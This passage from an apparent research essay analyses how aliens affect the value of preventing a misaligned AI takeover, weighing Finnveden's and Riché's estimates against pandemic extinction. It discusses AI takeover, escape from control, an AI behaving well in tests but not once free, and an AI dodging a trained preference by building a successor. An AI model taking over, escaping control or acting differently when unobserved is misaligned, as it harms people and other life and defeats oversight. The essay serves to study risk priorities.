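In Finnveden's formula, v covers any intelligence that expands from Earth. To see the effect of misalignment, let v be the value of each unit of space held by people or an aligned AI, and let u be the value of each unit held by a misaligned AI.

| Who expands from Earth | Value of each unit of space |
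|---|---|
| People or an aligned AI | v |
| A misaligned AI | u |
| Nobody | qa |

Aligning an AI that was going to expand anyway gains v − u per unit of space. This gain doesn't depend on q or a, because aliens lose the space whether or not the AI is aligned. The presence of aliens lowers the total gain, since Finnveden estimates that competition leaves Earth with an average of about 5% of the space its probes could reach. He considers this factor of 20 unimportant because estimates of how much value the future could hold differ by tens of orders of magnitude.

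Harm to aliens adds more to the case for preventing misalignment if the alternative is that nothing leaves Earth. Never releasing an expanding AI then gains qa − u per unit. If the AI would make nothing of value, u is zero and the gain is qa, which exists only if aliens would otherwise have settled the space. Someone with no interest in human space settlement would still have this reason to stop the AI. If the AI would fill space with suffering, u is negative, and stopping it would be worthwhile even if there were no aliens.

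The gains are related by

v − u = (v − qa) + (qa − u).

The value of aligning the AI is the value of stopping it from expanding plus the value of having people expand instead. If aliens are more common or more valuable, the first value is higher and the second is lower by the same amount, so the total doesn't change.

### Compared with other causes of extinction

A pandemic that killed everyone would leave the space to aliens, so preventing it gains v − qa. Suppose alien civilizations are as valuable as human ones (a = v), the AI's space is worthless (u = 0), and q is 0.64, as in Finnveden's main simulation. Preventing the pandemic then gains 0.36v, while preventing an AI takeover gains v, about 2.8 times as much. Lowering the chance of an AI takeover by one percentage point would therefore be worth as much as lowering the chance of extinction from other causes by about 2.8 points. If q is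 0.7, the rounded figure in Finnveden's summary, preventing a takeover gains about 3.3 times as much.

With no aliens, the ratio would be 1. Aliens change the ratio only by making the pandemic less bad for the use of space, since the AI takeover loses v whether or not they exist.

The table shows what happens with other values of a and u, with v set to 1 and q to 0.64.

| Value of alien space (a) | Value of the AI's space (u) | Gain from aligning the AI | Gain from averting extinction by other means | Ratio of the two gains | Gain from keeping a misaligned AI on Earth |
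|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.36 | 2.8 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.68 | 1.5 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.64 | 0.6 | −0.64 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.36 | 5.6 | 1.64 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 1.64 | 1.2 | 0.36 |

The ratio would halve if the AI's space were half as valuable as humanity's, and double if the AI did as much harm as people would do good. Someone who expects aliens to be that harmful would conclude, contrary to Finnveden, that extinction is worse than a takeover by an AI that makes nothing of value, because the AI would keep the aliens out.

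Aliens could also be better than people. If a were more than about 1.6 times v, human expansion would itself do harm by displacing them. If both humans and aliens would cause more suffering than happiness, human expansion improves matters only if the aliens would be at least 1.6 times as bad as humans.

All these ratios leave out the eight billion people alive today, who would die in either disaster. Counting their deaths adds the same amount to both sides of each ratio and brings it closer to 1. For example, if their deaths matter as much as all the space humanity could settle, the ratio in the first row falls from 2.8 to 2/1.36, or about 1.5. Someone who cares almost entirely about people alive today can ignore the difference aliens make.

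The formula also assumes that twice as much space is worth twice as much. The philosopher William MacAskill questions this in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. He imagines a happy, peaceful society that stays in the solar system until the Sun dies. If value rises in proportion to resources, that society achieves less than one part in 10²² of the possible value, because there are about 10²² stars to settle. MacAskill finds this very hard to believe, though he says the alternatives have serious problems too.

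If extra space adds less and less value, displacement does much less harm. In the border example with a rival 3 billion light-years away, the AI takes about 7% of the rival's potential territory. If every doubling of territory added the same value, the rival would lose only about 0.15% of its value. But a society the AI destroyed would still lose all of its value.

### How much depends on the existence of neighbours

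Finnveden's range for q of 49% to 81% would put the ratio between 2 and 5, and his looser range of 30% to 95% would put it between 1.4 and 20. But both ranges depend on SIA or something equivalent.

Without it, the effect nearly disappears. Suppose there is an 85% chance that Earth has no rivals within reach, roughly Cook's estimate under SSA, and a 15% chance that the universe is as crowded as in Finnveden's simulation. In the empty universe, an AI from Earth gets everything within reach and displaces nobody. In the crowded one, it gets 5% and displaces aliens from 64% of that. Averaged over both cases, the share of its territory that it takes from aliens is

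(0.15 × 0.05 × 0.64) / (0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.05) ≈ 0.6%.

The ratio is then 1.006. Even a fairly large chance of a crowded universe makes little difference, because most of the expected space settled from Earth is in the cases where nobody else wants it. Ord has said he thinks humanity is more likely to be alone in the region it can affect, although he considers other civilizations plausible enough to be worth analysing. People who share his view have little reason to change their priorities because of displaced aliens.

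Humanity's successors might also come from Earth. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) point out in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that if people died out, another animal species might build a civilization and settle space, as might aliens or an uncontrolled AI. A pandemic that killed all humans would leave other animals that chance, but an expanding AI that used Earth for raw material would end it.

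MacAskill has suggested that someone could reasonably assign a 90% chance to another technological species evolving on Earth and a 90% chance to aliens settling humanity's share of space. If the two events were independent and the replacements were as valuable as people, averting human extinction would preserve only 1% of the value of that space, and averting an AI takeover would be worth 100 times as much.

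But a 90% chance of a second technological species looks high. In Tremlett's debate, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen finds it plausible that evolution rarely produces a culture that accumulates technology over generations. If so, a pandemic that killed everyone would probably end advanced life on Earth for good. Watson's work on hard steps supports his view, because it includes the origin of humans among the few improbable steps in evolution.

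### Life already living there

Finnveden's formula counts the space that aliens would have settled, but leaves out quiet life that the AI would kill on arrival. Let h be the value of that life per unit of space. If people would have spared it, aligning the AI gains

v − u + h.

If people would have destroyed quiet life as well, h cancels out and the gain is still v − u. So this harm strengthens the case for alignment only if an expansion under human control would treat aliens better than a misaligned AI would.

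The gain from never releasing the AI also depends on what the neighbours would have done. It is qa − u + h if they would have spared quiet life, and qa − u + (1 − q)h if they would have destroyed it wherever they settled.

The size of h depends on what people value. For someone who adds up all welfare, it is tiny. Even if every habitable planet in the galaxy had life, and quiet aliens got as much value from each unit of energy as human settlers, counting them would raise the gain from alignment by only about one part in 700 billion, because living planets catch so little starlight. q already covers any chance that these aliens would later settle space themselves.

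The harm can look far larger to someone who mainly objects to killing. In the earlier example, one technological society arises per large galaxy every ten billion years, and each lasts a million years. With the 5% share in Finnveden's results, the AI would find about 10,000 living societies. If each had ten billion members, the AI would kill 100 trillion individuals, about 12,000 times the number of people alive today. The example requires that almost no society ever expands, perhaps one in a million if Hanson and colleagues are right about how often expansion begins.

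In the scenario that Cook found fits both anthropic rules best, there is about one technological society per 1.4 million galaxies, and an AI from Earth gets around 20 million galaxies. About 14 technological societies would ever arise in those galaxies. If each lasted a million years at some point in a ten-billion-year period, the expected number alive when the AI arrived would be 0.0014. At ten billion individuals per society, that is an expected 14 million individuals, less than 0.2% of the number of people alive today.

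The two scenarios differ by a factor of about seven million in the number of aliens killed, so nobody can say whether an AI takeover would kill more aliens than people. Someone who gives the first scenario even a 1% chance should expect about 120 alien deaths for each human death, though SIA and the Fermi observation may justify a much lower chance.

People who care about making individuals better off, but not about creating more of them, have a distinctive reason to care about aliens. The independent researcher Michael St Jules sums up this view, which he holds, as "Make people happy, not make happy people." MacAskill replied in Tremlett's debate that almost anything people do changes who will exist in the future, so it is hard to benefit any particular future person. This difficulty doesn't apply to aliens in a distant galaxy, because until something from Earth reaches them, the same individuals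 will be born there whatever people do here.

An AI that arrived there would therefore harm individuals who would have existed anyway. On a view like this, the lives that human settlers might have lived add nothing to the case for alignment, and protecting aliens alive when the AI arrives could be a large part of it. St Jules's own view is broader, since he also wants to prevent bad lives and make sure people who come to exist live well.

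### Whether other civilizations could replace humanity

Maxime Riché has developed the comparison with extinction furthest. His *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* sets out two hypotheses. The Civ-Saturation Hypothesis is that expanding civilizations will claim most resources whether or not humanity produces one. The Civ-Similarity Hypothesis is that humanity's civilization would create about as much value per unit of resources as the others.

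In Finnveden's formula, the hypotheses mean that q is close to 1 and a is close to v. Then v − qa is close to zero, and whether humanity settles space makes little difference to the universe as a whole. Riché's best guess for q is 84%, and he cautiously assumes that aliens would get 90% as much value from each unit as people would. Multiplying these gives about 75%. Preventing extinction would keep only the remaining quarter of the value of the space, so preventing an AI takeover would be worth about four times as much.

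Riché draws three conclusions for people who care equally about everyone and about the far future:

- They should give much lower priority to pandemics and nuclear war, though these would remain important for people alive today.
- They should give somewhat lower priority to AI safety work that mainly keeps humanity from dying out and does little to improve the values of whatever expands.
- They should give more attention to stopping a misaligned AI from settling space, which he calls "Plan B AI Safety".

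The second conclusion has an unpleasant implication if an early AI could kill everyone but was too weak to maintain its own machines afterwards. Such an AI would never reach any aliens, so it would be a much smaller disaster than an AI that survived if only the effects in space counted. Anyone who gives real weight to the eight billion people it would kill would still have a strong reason to stop it.

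The 84% figure also depends on an unusual view of decisions. Riché says the first hypothesis looks fairly accurate under evidential decision theory, if people treat their choice as one that exact copies of themselves elsewhere also make. Those copies are most numerous where civilizations are common. He accepts that the hypothesis may be quite wrong if people count only what their own actions cause.

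He gives two reasons for expecting civilizations to be similar in value. Nobody knows how a species' traits affect what its descendants will do over billions of years, and this uncertainty should shrink any expected difference in value. Evolution and competition may also allow only a narrow range of species to reach the point of expanding.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect a larger difference. What people would value after reflection probably depends partly on human culture and the human brain, so a civilization descended from people is more likely to create what they would value. They therefore think people should prefer human settlement. Even a moderate preference matters, since the ratio falls from 2.8 to 1.5 if aliens are half as valuable. Anthony DiGiovanni, whom Riché quotes, thinks arguments on either side will be weak because people have only one example of a species that might settle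 space. Humans have extended moral concern beyond their own tribes, but they have also committed genocide and built factory farms.

Tyler John, an AI researcher with a doctorate in philosophy, objected in Tremlett's debate that he can influence what people do with the future but not what aliens do. Since he thinks the best futures are far better than middling ones, he doesn't expect human and alien futures to be similar. Riché answered that his hypothesis is about how much value each civilization is likely to create, not how much control anyone has over it.

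MacAskill made a related objection. Suppose people could raise the value of Earth's future above V by working hard, or let it fall below V through carelessness. Any choice about which of these values to assume for aliens' futures seems arbitrary, and people who can change their own prospects should be able to judge whether they are doing better or worse than a typical civilization. Riché thought the problem was small as long as people can change the expected value by less than about 1%, but acknowledged that it could be large for those who choose the values of the first superintelligence.

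That exception covers the most important case, because alignment work can achieve much only if people can do a lot to improve the expected value of their future. If they can, a human civilization that succeeds could be much better than a typical alien one, and preventing extinction becomes more valuable again. Riché's argument is most persuasive to people who think humanity's chances of alignment are about average and hard to change.

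John also asked why, if aliens are acceptable replacements, people shouldn't let a misaligned AI loose. Riché replied that an alien civilization has some chance of aligning its own AI with good values, whereas a misaligned AI has by definition failed. This is a good reason to expect u to be lower than a. But if uncertainty about the far future shrinks the difference between humans and aliens, it should also shrink the difference between either of them and the AI. With q at 0.64 and aliens as valuable as people, the ratio drops from 2.8 to 1.4 if the AI's space is worth half as much as theirs.

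MacAskill thinks the presence of aliens is a reason to favour improving the future over preventing total extinction, but he expects it to lower the value of preventing extinction by at most a factor of ten. Riché agrees, unless life turns out to be more common than he thinks or intelligence would soon evolve again on Earth.

### Reasons to think aliens add little

For most decisions about AI, the danger to people is reason enough to be careful. The US government puts what Americans would pay to prevent one death at about $10 million, and MacAskill uses this figure to show how much people would be willing to pay to avoid extinction. At that rate, cutting the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country by 0.1 percentage points would be worth over $1 trillion. Tremlett doubts that a figure designed for small safety decisions can be applied to a catastrophe this large. But even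 a hundredth of that sum would justify large efforts to prevent an AI takeover, without counting any harm to aliens.

Possible harm to aliens can still change some decisions, such as how to divide resources between AI and other dangers, and which failures to guard against most. It also affects whether a risk that people accept for themselves is fair. People might agree to build a dangerous AI because they hope it will cure diseases and make them rich, but aliens would share the danger without having agreed to it or getting any of the benefits.

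It would be inconsistent to blame a misaligned AI for displacing aliens if people would otherwise take all the space they could themselves. This is why a and q cancel when an aligned AI replaces a misaligned one. But people could leave some space to aliens. If aliens are as valuable as humans, giving them half of it wouldn't change the total value, though it would be fairer. People could also spare inhabited planets, which an indifferent AI would have no reason to do.

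Aliens may also lose control of their own AIs, which could leave less value for an AI from Earth to destroy. If Soares is right that a third of advanced species do so, and those AIs create nothing of value, the average value of alien space is two-thirds of v. An AI from Earth then destroys 0.64 × 0.67v, or 0.43v, per unit instead of 0.64v, so the loss from displacement falls by a third.

In the comparison with pandemics, the gap even widens, because humanity faces the same danger. If people avoid a pandemic, they may still build a misaligned AI later. With a one-in-three chance of that, preventing the pandemic gains only

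0.67v − 0.43v = 0.24v,

and aligning an expanding AI is worth about four times as much. If nearly every species lost control, displacing aliens would cost almost nothing. A civilization that kept its AI aligned would then be very rare, and people would have all the more reason to try to become one.

Discounting the future gives no reason to care about humans in the far future but ignore aliens living then. Hanson and colleagues expect humanity's descendants to meet another expanding civilization in 200 million to two billion years. If people discount the future by even one part in a million per year, a loss 200 million years away counts for about 10⁻⁸⁷ of its full value, which seems too little to affect decisions today. The same discount applies to the human settlements that would otherwise be there. Quiet life could be much closer. If it occurs once per million stars, an AI could reach the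 nearest inhabited system in about 500 years.

A better argument from distance is that people don't need to decide anything about aliens now. Finnveden notes that future rulers of Earth who cared about encounters with aliens could probably study them better than people today. They will have millions of years to do so if alignment succeeds. But if it fails, nobody will be able to correct the AI later, and its treatment of aliens will depend on the goals it had when people lost control.

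### What people could do differently now

MacAskill lists making AI-controlled futures better as a separate goal from keeping people in control. He thinks almost nobody works on it, and that there is little public interest even in whether an AI that killed everyone would go on to create a better or worse future. He points out that work on AI takeover looked nearly impossible to fund or staff a decade earlier, but dozens of organizations now do it.

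Riché proposes training early AI systems to actively want not to settle space. Indifference to space would not be enough, since the AI could still want the resources there. Developers could remove the preference once they had an AI that reliably accepted correction, so that people could still settle space themselves.

The main weakness of training AIs to prefer not to settle space is that developers would be relying on training in exactly the cases where training had failed. Finnveden has made this point about training AIs to be kind, noting that if AIs take over anyway, people evidently had little control over their values. A preference against settling space might survive where more complicated values did not, since it is simpler to state and to test. But an AI could technically satisfy this preference by building another AI that lacked it, so the preference would have to cover anything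 the AI made or helped to launch.

Riché has tried to estimate how useful it would be to stop a misaligned AI from expanding, compared with improving alignment. He uses his 75% figure and assumes that a misaligned AI has an even chance of expanding, that equal effort goes into each option, and that a probability is hardest to change when it is close to 0 or 1. If alignment has a 50% chance of success, stopping expansion is worth 56% as much as improving alignment. If alignment has only a 1% chance, the figure is 19%, because his model then assumes that aliens mostly fail too and would create little value with the space. In both cases, alignment work is more useful for the same effort, but not by enough to rule out some people working on the alternative.

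A less ambitious aim is to ensure that an AI that does expand isn't cruel. MacAskill notes that an AI promoting suffering would be much worse than one promoting something worthless. By the formula, raising u from −v to zero gains as much as raising it from zero to v. Even if developers can't make a model's goals good, they could therefore check for signs that it wants others to suffer or enjoys revenge, and prioritize those signs highly.

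The same work could reduce the danger of war. Finnveden estimates that an expansion from Earth would add a second claimant to about 1.7% of the space it could reach. Probes travelling at 80% of light speed could reach about ten billion galaxies, so the expansion could cause conflict in around 170 million of them. An AI that kept its promises and preferred bargaining to fighting would be less dangerous to its neighbours, whatever its other goals. Developers can already test for these traits in negotiations between AI systems, though an AI that behaves well in a test may not continue to do so once it has escaped control.

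Developers could also try to give AI systems a weak preference for leaving inhabited worlds alone. Protecting quiet life would take far fewer resources than preventing displacement. An AI could let sunlight reach every habitable planet in the galaxy by giving up about a trillionth of its resources, but leaving aliens everything they would have settled would mean giving up an average of 64% of its territory, by Finnveden's estimate. The preference should be for leaving living things as they are, not merely for having them around.

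Magnus Vinding, who writes about reducing suffering and whom Riché also quotes, argues that people who focus only on human survival are likely to neglect what an AI might do to others in the universe. Developers who write down how their models should behave could explicitly include other civilizations with almost no extra work.

Finally, governments could agree not to launch self-replicating probes until they had much better evidence that the AI controlling them was aligned. Waiting a thousand years would put about 3,000 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies out of reach. It would also move a border with a rival about 400 light-years closer to Earth if both sides travelled at 80% of light speed. A ban wouldn't stop an AI that had already escaped, but it could prevent people from giving a misaligned AI its first probes by mistake.
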